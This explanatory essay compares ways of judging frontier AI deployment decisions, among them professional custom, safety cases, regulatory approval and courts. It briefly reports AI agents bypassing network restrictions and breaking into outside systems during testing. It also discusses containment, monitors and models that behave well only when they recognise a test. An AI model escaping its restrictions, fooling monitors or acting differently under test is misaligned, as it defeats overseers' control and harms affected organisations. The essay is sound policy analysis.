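# How Frontier AI Deployment Decisions Should Be Judged: Professional Standards, Safety Cases, Regulatory Approval and the Courts

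## Deployment decisions and the four ways of judging them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies train such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The company that trains a model, its developer, normally also decides when and how to deploy it, meaning to put it to use through a public launch, a limited release to selected partners, or use within the company. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), a paper on how other industries limit danger, suggests that the risks to public safety could stem largely from a small number of company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a finished model.

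People agree much less on how to tell a sound decision from an unsound one. One approach compares the developer's conduct with what competent professionals in the field do. Another requires the developer to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Someone else then reviews it. Lawmakers can also require a regulator's permission before release, or leave the matter to the courts, which mostly review decisions after someone has been harmed.

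### What a developer decides

A deployment decision is usually a choice among degrees of release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises earlier work that places these on a gradient. At one end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, the developer admits users in stages, or lets the public use the model through a website or a programming interface. At the far end, it publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. The developer gives up some control with each step towards open release. While a model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can monitor use, enforce rules and cut off access, but it can do none of this for copies that people run from downloaded weights.

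For this reason *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) treats gradual release as a safety measure in itself. The developer starts with a few users on a hosted service, where it can update or withdraw the model with little disruption, and widens access as it learns more. It considers releasing the weights only after this period, and only if it is confident that the model poses minimal systemic risk.

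Safeguards are part of the same decision. A developer that finds the risk too high can add protections and test again. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a loop in which the developer reassesses after every change until the risk is acceptable, or else halts the deployment or recalls the model. The launch-day sign-off therefore comes after many other decisions. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) puts the number in the hundreds, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A reviewer who looks only at the sign-off will miss most of what made the release safe or unsafe.

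Holding a model back is also a deployment decision. In September 2026 OpenAI judged GPT-6.1 Astra by the company's own standard and chose not to release it because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

### Why internal use counts

There is good support for using "deployment" to mean more than release to outsiders, although some writers limit it to that. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and found that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release.

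There are also practical reasons for the broader usage. A developer's own staff get its most capable models first, sometimes long before anyone else, and use them for sensitive work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, generating training data and maintaining core infrastructure among these "privileged tasks". A model with hidden faults, or one that an attacker had compromised, could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or poison the training data of its successors. The public would then receive a model whose problems came from an earlier one it never had access to. Internal use is also substantial. Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model made its staff four times as productive on average.

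Outsiders see little of how developers use their models internally. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries, and the EU's code of practice asks for a description of how the developer has used the model. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what a developer should disclose about internal deployments. Developers can also set their own rules. In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

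Events in 2026 gave the argument some force. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that, between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google, all from testing. These are borderline cases under the definition because a model under test is not yet in use, but that distinction would hardly matter to the organisations affected. A standard that applies only from the public launch would have missed all of these incidents.

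### Four questions for any standard

Whoever judges a deployment needs an answer to four questions: how safe is safe enough, who decides, when, and who must prove what.

Ziosi and colleagues note that in aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, rather than individual companies. Frontier AI developers set their own limits, and mostly define them by capability (what the model can do) rather than by risk (how likely harm is and how bad it would be). Some developers will not release a model that exceeds a limit, while others will release it once they have strengthened its safeguards. Two developers with identical test results could therefore reach opposite decisions while following their own policies. There is also no settled method for adding up risks as different as cyberattacks and discrimination, or for deciding whether one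 unacceptable risk makes the whole model unacceptable.

Within a company, the decision to deploy can rest with very few people. Anthropic's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the final say to the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". If they chose to proceed, they had to share the decision and its supporting documents with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before moving forward. The quoted passages mention outside feedback but don't mention anyone outside the company having the power to block the decision.

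By July 2026 the heads of three leading developers wanted outside scrutiny before release but disagreed about who should provide it, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a federal agency that would have the power to block models from the start. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body, overseen by the federal government, that would begin with voluntary reviews. Sam Altman of OpenAI argued for a US-led international forum that would certify companies and countries.

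A reviewer who acts before release can stop harm but has to rely on forecasts, while one who acts afterwards knows what happened but cannot undo an injury or recall published weights. Rosenbacke and colleagues conclude that control over irreversible decisions is meaningful only if somebody can exercise it before the point of no return.

The burden of proof deserves more attention than it gets. Doubt counts against release if the developer must show that a model is safe, but in favour of release if a critic must show that it is dangerous. Because so much about frontier models remains uncertain, the side that carries the burden will often lose, whatever the merits.

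| Standard | How safe is safe enough? | Who decides? | When? | Who must prove what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional standards | As safe as competent developers ordinarily make it | The developer, with its peers as judges | Before release, with possible peer review later | A critic must show that the developer fell short of accepted practice |
| Safety case | Risk below a stated threshold, for a stated use and setting | The developer argues; a reviewer accepts or rejects | Before release, with later updates | The developer must show that the model is safe enough |
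| Regulatory approval | The level that the law or the regulator sets | The regulator | Before release | The developer must satisfy the regulator |
| Courts | What reasonable care required at the time | A judge or jury | Usually after harm | The injured party must usually prove carelessness, and that it caused the harm |

The rows describe pure types, but real systems mix them. For example, a regulator can ask for a safety case, and a court can look to professional custom when it decides what reasonable care required. When a government blocks a model, a judge may also have to decide whether the government acted lawfully, a role that does not fit in the table.

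### Judging the decision and judging the outcome

All four standards face the difficulty that the results of a deployment decision depend partly on luck. Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, have equally capable models. Alder tests for ten weeks, answers an engineer's warning in writing and admits users in stages, which leaves a 1% chance of a serious incident in the first year. Birch skips most of the tests, ignores the same warning and launches to everyone at once, which leaves a 20% chance. But a user of Alder's model finds a flaw that no reasonable test would have caught and breaks into a hospital's network, while Birch has no serious incident that year. Anyone who judges by results will punish Alder and congratulate Birch, and other developers will learn that testing is not worth the effort.

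People judge decisions partly by how they turn out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave participants descriptions of medical decisions and money gambles, along with their outcomes. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the person deciding, so the outcome gave them no further evidence about the quality of the choice. They still rated both the thinking and the person more favourably when the outcome was good. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the first experiment, which had only 20 participants, with 692 and again found the effect. Juries and legislative committees usually consider a deployment decision after something has gone wrong, so they are badly placed to avoid this bias.

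Outcomes still deserve some weight. Suppose an outsider knows nothing about a developer and thinks it equally likely to resemble Alder or Birch. After a serious incident, the probability that it resembles Birch rises from 50% to about 95%. After a quiet year, it falls only to about 45%. A serious incident is therefore an excellent reason to open an inquiry, but one quiet year is almost no reason to skip one. The outsider could learn more from a longer record, since Birch would have only about a one-in-nine chance of getting through ten such years without an incident. But developers replace their models within months, and a clean record with one model may be weak evidence about the next.

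Once an inquiry has the test results and the internal warnings, it should give them more weight than the outcome. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a review of this kind, triggered by a sufficiently serious outcome or a credible sign that the process failed. The reviewers ask whether the developer disclosed the evidence, stated its uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and left its critics unpunished. One weakness, which Rosenbacke and colleagues partly concede, is that staff can write up a challenge after the decision, so the file shows dissent that never had a chance to change it. An honest and complete file can also support the wrong conclusion.

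### Competence and accountability

A good way of judging deployments therefore has to deliver two separate things. The first is competence, or reaching the right answer on the evidence. Alder's decision ended badly, but it was competent because the evidence available at the time supported it.

The second is accountability. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a professional body. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can include a veto or a ruined reputation as well as a fine. Someone other than the forum can impose them, as when an auditor exposes a failure and leaves the penalty to parliament.

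Under this definition, transparency alone does not make a developer accountable. A developer that publishes a long safety report has informed the public, but no particular body has to read the report, question the developer or act on what it finds. Bovens regards the possibility of consequences as the difference between providing information and being held to account.

People who judge whether a model should be released often have either competence or accountability, but not both. A panel of the developer's best engineers may judge a model very well but answer to nobody outside the company. An elected official who blocks a release is accountable to voters but may understand little about the model.

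### Who decides in December 2026

For the most part, developers decide for themselves whether to deploy a model. California's SB 53, which has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies check their claims. The title of Singer, Bateman and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026) sums up this approach. The EU's AI Act imposes further obligations. US federal testing of models' hacking abilities is voluntary, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers can now also give Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models, because Washington has dropped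 its objection, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). In September six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements and that President Trump said AI firms should police themselves. The signatories have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Developers also face the threat of later action, through lawsuits or through improvised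 intervention like Washington's two in the summer of 2026, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

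## Professional standards: judging by what competent developers do

A professional standard would compare a developer's decision to release a frontier AI model with what competent developers would have done on the same evidence. Surgeons and engineers are mostly judged by their peers in this way. This is the closest of the four standards to present practice, because developers already write most of the rules they follow.

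The first argument for professional standards is that developers may understand things about their systems that regulators do not. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* makes this point and notes that rules prescribing every safeguard could quickly become obsolete. A duty to keep effective controls, and to let independent experts test them, may last longer than a regulation on how to build a model.

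Norms can also change faster than statutes. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in June 2026 that legislation is essential, but that self-governance is more nimble, though less forceful. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, agree that legislation is slow, and say a law about one generation of technology tends to arrive when companies are already working on the next. Yoshino and Lemos both sit on the Oversight Board, which Meta launched in 2019 as an independent check on its social media platforms.

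Peers are also good at spotting poor work. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to break into a test network. An engineer from another developer would ask how many attempts the model had and whether it had refused a task it could do, while a civil servant might simply take the result as good news. In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse. The models were already on the market, so the exercise could not stop a launch, but it showed that rivals can review each other's work.

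### How far AI development is a profession

Society defers to doctors for reasons beyond their expertise. A profession normally has a shared body of knowledge, requirements for entry, a duty to people other than the employer, and a way to discipline its members. AI development has part of the shared body of knowledge and very little of the rest.

Developers share many methods for finding out what a model can do, and a competent engineer can tell a careful test from a careless one. Developers know much less about how to turn a test result into a probability of harm. A developer with a new model has nothing comparable to the records of millions of births that an obstetrician can draw on.

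Nobody needs a licence to work on a frontier model. The United States tried licensing software engineers, with little success. NCEES, which writes the country's engineering licence exams, dropped its software engineering exam in 2019 after only 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings. AI companies' auditors may face entry requirements before their engineers do. New Californian laws create a validation process for AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

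The duty beyond the employer has little practical force. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics treats the public good as the primary consideration, but developers can hire people who have never joined the association, and members who break the code can lose at most their membership. A structural engineer has more power, because in many places a building project cannot lawfully go ahead without a licensed engineer's signature. An AI researcher who thinks a model is unsafe can object, resign or talk to a journalist, but objecting may achieve little. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

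Discipline is weaker still, because an AI researcher whom one company dismisses for carelessness can join another, whereas a doctor who loses a licence cannot practise. Yoshino and Lemos propose company-level oversight by a body that can make binding decisions, chooses its own members, has money the company cannot take back and applies standards the company cannot change for its own convenience. They praise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as a real innovation, but it covers only one company, and no body with these powers covers the whole field.

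This weakens the case for deference. When a court defers to medical opinion, it relies on people who could lose their own licences and who mostly do not work for the defendant. A court that deferred to AI developers' opinion today would largely be deferring to the few companies that employ them.

### Where the norms come from

Although AI development is not a profession, it has norms. The most important are safety frameworks, in which developers set out which risks they test for and what they do when a model reaches a stated level of danger. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish these frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records that twelve had done so, while six others that made the promise, including the French developer Mistral, had not.

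Evaluation practice is a second source. Before a major release, leading developers usually test for dangerous capabilities, ask specialists to try to defeat the safeguards, and publish the results in a model card or system card. These practices are well established but not universal. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

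Standards bodies have published more general guidance. In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for how a company manages AI, and outside firms can certify that a company meets them. Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. Such a certificate is evidence that a company has an orderly process, with named people responsible and regular reviews, but little evidence that a particular model is safe to release, because the standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities.

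The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, publishes the guidance that comes closest to addressing release decisions. Its reports on capability tests, risk thresholds, safeguards and outside assessments describe emerging practice in useful detail. However, the forum's members are the companies whose conduct a reviewer would want to judge, and the forum cannot stop a release.

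Newer pledges broaden earlier commitments more than they make them precise. In November 2026 ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere, joined six governments in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to follow common technical standards and allow some independent testing, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

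### How the safety frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, published the most detailed comparison of the twelve frameworks. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. Risk identification covers how a developer finds what could go wrong. Risk analysis covers how much risk it will accept and how it measures risk. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

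A framework could score from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment) on each criterion. A promise that the company "will" do something scored higher than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed all the results.

| Developer | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
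| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
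| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best practice of any developer, combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark, which the researchers call aspirational because AI companies have had only a few years to develop practices that took other industries decades. Scoring below the last row is harder to excuse, because that row combines the best score any developer achieved on each criterion. A company could reach its 54%, three times the median, by copying commitments its rivals have already made. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily borrow practices from other industries. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero.

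The best score in risk analysis was lower than the best score in any other area, which suggests that the whole field is weak there. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many relied on words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. None published estimates of the probability and severity of the risks it had identified. The frameworks therefore give a reviewer little evidence of what competent developers consider safe enough.

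The study is better evidence of what developers have promised than of which developer is safest. The researchers scored only the documents, so a careless company with a detailed policy would outscore a careful one with a vague policy. They also gave credit for having a process without checking whether it was any good. The ranking depends heavily on these choices. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also looks at other evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that the researchers had scored.

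Companies that can quickly update their frameworks to cover a new danger can also quickly relax them to permit a new product, which complicates the argument from speed. The study found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cybersecurity tests, and in August it published a final framework without them.

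Several developers measure the risk of their models partly against what competitors have already released. This is somewhat reasonable, because a model that adds nothing to what attackers can already get does little extra harm. But if each company treats the others' releases as its baseline, a series of small steps can raise risk across the field to a level that none of them would have accepted at the start.

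### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) gives its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to four layers of control:

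1. Internal controls that monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should also prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls are working and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
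4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company acts on them.

Infosecurity Magazine notes that the wording about hacking followed a series of incidents in developers' own tests, including four in which Anthropic's Claude models got into outside systems without authorisation.

Trump called the voluntary Accord "morally binding". Amodei signed it but told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the meeting but did not sign. Both companies nevertheless have their own safety frameworks.

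How much the Accord adds depends on the company. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* says the Accord's commitments do not appear to go much further than existing ones, and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they would embed outside evaluators. That assessment is fair for these two leaders, but internal checks and board oversight look like a larger step, at least on paper, for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, whose frameworks scored between 12% and 16% on governance.

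The third layer has a gap that better auditing alone would not close. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but a company could intend its controls to do too little. If its policy is to test a model for two days and it does so every time, the auditor can truthfully report that the control works. The auditor has no mandate to judge whether two days was enough, which is the question that matters for a release decision.

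National Law Review points out that the signatories also left open who may serve as an auditor, what counts as independence and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment through reviews of very different rigour. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it assesses. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules about who may provide it, but accountants have long worried about firms auditing their own work.

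The timetable makes the problem worse. According to Stan, the deadline for minimum internal standards for technical controls is 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. An auditor could spend its first month without a settled standard to apply, and the company that pays the auditor will write that standard.

The most consequential part may be the signatories' promise, outside the four layers, to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. These meetings could in time produce the common professional standard that the field lacks. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the promise might also serve as the antitrust waiver that Amodei had wanted for safety talks between competitors. Crowell & Moring, however, note that the meetings may themselves raise antitrust concerns and that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development.

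Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere, a smaller developer, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who is writing them. Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve, which gives it its own reasons to resist its rivals' rules, but that does not make the objection wrong. Large companies can set requirements that only they can afford, and they can just as easily agree on requirements that none of them would find hard to meet.

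### How courts treat custom

Courts have long had to decide how much weight to give the argument that everyone in a trade does the same thing. The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1932. In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the east coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio, so their masters missed the forecasts that had sent other tugs into shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but the court still held the tugs at fault. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care is required.

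*The T.J. Hooper* still states the general American rule. Custom is evidence of reasonable care, often strong evidence, but a jury may find that the whole trade was careless.

Courts have usually treated medicine more favourably. In the English case of *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy. The hospital had not given him a muscle relaxant, and doctors disagreed about whether it should have. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice, even when other doctors reject it. The jury found for the hospital.

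Forty years later, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a condition by holding that a court need not accept expert opinion that lacks a logical basis. A two-year-old boy had suffered brain damage after a doctor failed to attend him when he had trouble breathing. Experts disagreed about whether a competent doctor who did attend would have put a tube into his airway. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that the experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits, but he expected judges to reject the views of competent experts only rarely, and the boy's family lost.

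Developers would do much better under *Bolam* than under *The T.J. Hooper*. Under *Bolam*, a company that had released a model after brief testing could call as witnesses engineers from a rival that tests equally briefly, and the court would have to accept their practice unless it was illogical. American courts have shown little interest in extending such deference to software. In *Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register* (1979), a federal court in New Jersey declined to recognise a claim for "computer malpractice". Professional status would have brought a duty of greater skill as well as the protection of custom.

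### Which rule suits a few rivals

*Bolam* has merit because judges and juries know little about frontier models, competent people disagree about how to test them, and a developer should not lose a case merely because it took the minority side in an honest technical dispute. Deference to expert practice also partly protects defendants from the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

But the rule assumes a large and fairly independent body of practitioners, such as the many thousands of doctors, none of whom can lower the standard alone. About five firms lead frontier AI. Suppose they test their models for ten, eight, eight, six and four weeks before release, and a court treats the median, eight weeks, as accepted practice. If one of the eight-week companies cuts its testing to six weeks, the median falls to six, and the company still meets the standard it has just lowered.

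Developers also have more incentive than doctors to leave out a precaution. Doing so may let them launch before their rivals, while much of the risk falls on people who never chose to use the model. A doctor usually gains little, and the harm would fall on the patient in front of them. Even in medicine, the UK Supreme Court stopped applying *Bolam* to the question of which risks a doctor must disclose, holding in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015) that patients are entitled to decide for themselves which risks to run. Engineers likewise have no special authority on how much danger the public should accept from a new model.

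*The T.J. Hooper* is therefore the better starting point for frontier AI. A developer that does less than its peers should have to explain why, and one that matches them should still have to show that the common practice made sense. The combined best practices in the SaferAI study resemble the radios on the better-equipped tugs. At least one company has already committed to each practice, so another cannot easily call it impossible. But a court would need evidence that a practice reduces risk at a tolerable cost before treating it as the standard, because one developer's new precaution may turn out to be useless.

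A drawback of the rule is that if a company's promise can become evidence against it or another company, lawyers will advise everyone to promise less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* acknowledges that detailed commitments may increase a developer's exposure to liability. Vague frameworks are a rational response to that advice, which is a reason to judge developers on their internal records as well as on what they publish.

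### What happened when doctors' standards changed

Medicine offers some evidence on whether changing the standard changes what practitioners do. Many American states once judged doctors by the custom of their own area, under the locality rule. Over several decades, states replaced this rule with a national standard at different times, so researchers could compare states that had switched with states that had not.

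Michael Frakes's *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (2013) used hospital discharge records from 1977 to 2005 to measure how far each state's use of treatments and diagnostic procedures, such as caesarean deliveries, differed from the national rate. After a state adopted the national standard, the gap shrank by 30% to 50%, whether the state had started above or below the national rate. A state that had been performing a procedure ten percentage points more often than the country as a whole would typically have moved three to five points closer. Frakes found no accompanying change in patients' health.

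That last result is a reason not to confuse uniformity with safety. Doctors changed their practice to match the standard, but patients did not measurably benefit, perhaps because the national rate was no closer to the right rate than the local one.

Frakes and Anupam Jena then studied quality directly in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016), again using hospital records and the staggered change in state laws. Their measures included deaths in hospital and admissions that good care should have prevented. The reform raised the legal standard of care in states where care was worse than the national average and lowered it in states where care was better. Frakes and Jena found signs that quality improved where the standard rose, but no evidence that it got worse where the standard fell.

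In frontier AI, each developer's own framework is the equivalent of the local standard. Judging every company by a common standard would probably make their practices more alike, and the second study suggests that companies with weaker practices would improve if the common standard were higher than their own. But a standard set at the median of the SaferAI scores would require nothing new of Anthropic or OpenAI, while one built from the best existing commitments would require every company to do more.

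The finding that care at better hospitals did not get worse is less reassuring for AI, because a developer that tests for longer than the rules require gives its rivals time to launch first. Giving better care than the law demands does not usually put a hospital behind its competitors, and its doctors still have professional reasons to keep up their standards.

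## Safety cases: judging the developer's own argument

A developer can do everything its competitors do and still release a dangerous model, because they may all have missed the same problem. A developer that has to make a safety case must show that its particular model is safe enough to release in the way it plans, and matching its peers' practice is not enough. Someone else then checks the argument for flaws.

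*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries adopted them after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics argued that companies were following detailed design rules without thinking hard enough about what could go wrong in their own systems.

### From claim to decision

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. For a frontier model, the whole process runs roughly as follows:

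1. The developer states a top claim, for example that the yearly chance of a particular catastrophe is below a given number.
2. It sets the scope by describing the model, who will have access, which safeguards will be running and how long the argument holds.
3. It breaks the top claim into sub-claims that would together make it true.
4. It gives evidence for each sub-claim, such as test results or expert reviews, and explains why that evidence is enough.
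5. It writes down its doubts, including what would make each sub-claim false.
6. A reviewer who did not write the case looks for errors and omissions.
7. A decision-maker, such as a board or a regulator, accepts the case, rejects it or sends it back.
8. The developer updates the case when the model, its safeguards or its uses change.

The top claim must be about the outcome, so it is not enough to show that the developer ran the usual tests or followed its own safety framework. As Buhl and colleagues explain, the developer must also justify the framework by arguing that a model below the framework's capability limits is safe enough to release.

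The scope matters because a model can become more capable after release, as people find better ways to prompt it and build tools around it. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues allows for a year of such progress. Once the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

### Unable, contained or trusted

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer might use into a few types. The simplest is that the model cannot cause the harm. If skilled testers have tried hard to get a model to carry out a serious cyberattack and it has failed every time, the developer hardly needs to discuss safeguards. This argument depends on the testers having brought out the model's full abilities, and it no longer holds once a model is capable enough to cause the harm.

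The developer can then argue that the model is contained, meaning that it could cause the harm but outside measures would stop it. These measures include isolating the model from other systems, monitoring what it does and blocking dangerous requests. Testers can check such measures by attacking them, but a model that understands how its monitors work may be harder to contain than the models in earlier tests.

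A developer that cannot rely on containment has to argue that the model can be trusted, meaning that it would not cause the harm even if it could. This argument is the hardest to support with evidence, because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. Clymer and colleagues also describe a more distant possibility, in which developers defer to the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible.

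Real safety cases combine these arguments. A developer might argue that its model cannot help design a new pathogen, that safeguards would stop criminals from using it for hacking, and that the model can be trusted not to attack anything of its own accord.

### A worked case

Suppose a developer called Rowan wants to offer a model to the public for one year through its own servers. Its top claim is that the chance of the model enabling a cyberattack with more than $1 billion of damage is below 1 in 1,000 for the year. Rowan supports this with four sub-claims:

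- About ten groups with the necessary skill will seriously try to misuse the model. Rowan bases this on advice from security agencies.
- Each group has a 5% chance of getting past the safeguards. Rowan hired 40 teams of testers to play the attackers, and two succeeded.
- A group that gets past the safeguards has a 10% chance of avoiding Rowan's monitoring for long enough to finish its work.
- A group that finishes has a 1% chance of causing damage on that scale.

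Multiplying these gives 10 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. The risk is half the threshold, so the case appears to succeed.

A reviewer might first notice that 40 is a small sample. With two successes, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, the upper end of a standard 95% confidence interval. The reviewer might then question the 10%, which Rowan measured by having ordinary testers try to avoid the monitoring. Any group skilled enough to beat the safeguards is probably also better than average at hiding. If half of these groups would escape notice, the risk is five times as high as Rowan thought.

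| What the reviewer assumes | Gets past safeguards | Avoids monitoring | Yearly risk | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rowan's own figures | 5% | 10% | 0.05% | Half |
| Rowan's test sample was lucky | 17% | 10% | 0.17% | 1.7 times |
| Groups that beat the safeguards also hide well | 5% | 50% | 0.25% | 2.5 times |
| Both | 17% | 50% | 0.85% | 8.5 times |

The second objection is more worrying because more testing of the same kind would not reveal the problem. Rowan could test each safeguard a thousand times and still be wrong about how often they fail together. To find out, it would have to take the teams that beat the safeguards and see how many also evade the monitoring.

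Rowan could also offer the model only to customers it had vetted. If this cut the number of serious attempts from ten to two, the risk would return to 1 in 2,000 even with the 50% figure. A good review can therefore lead to a narrower launch instead of a refusal.

The numbers in such a case are partly guesses, so a reviewer shouldn't treat 0.05% as a measurement. They are mainly useful for finding out which guess matters most. If Rowan had written only that it had "robust safeguards and extensive monitoring", a reviewer couldn't have seen that its argument depended on the two failing separately.

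### Where the threshold comes from

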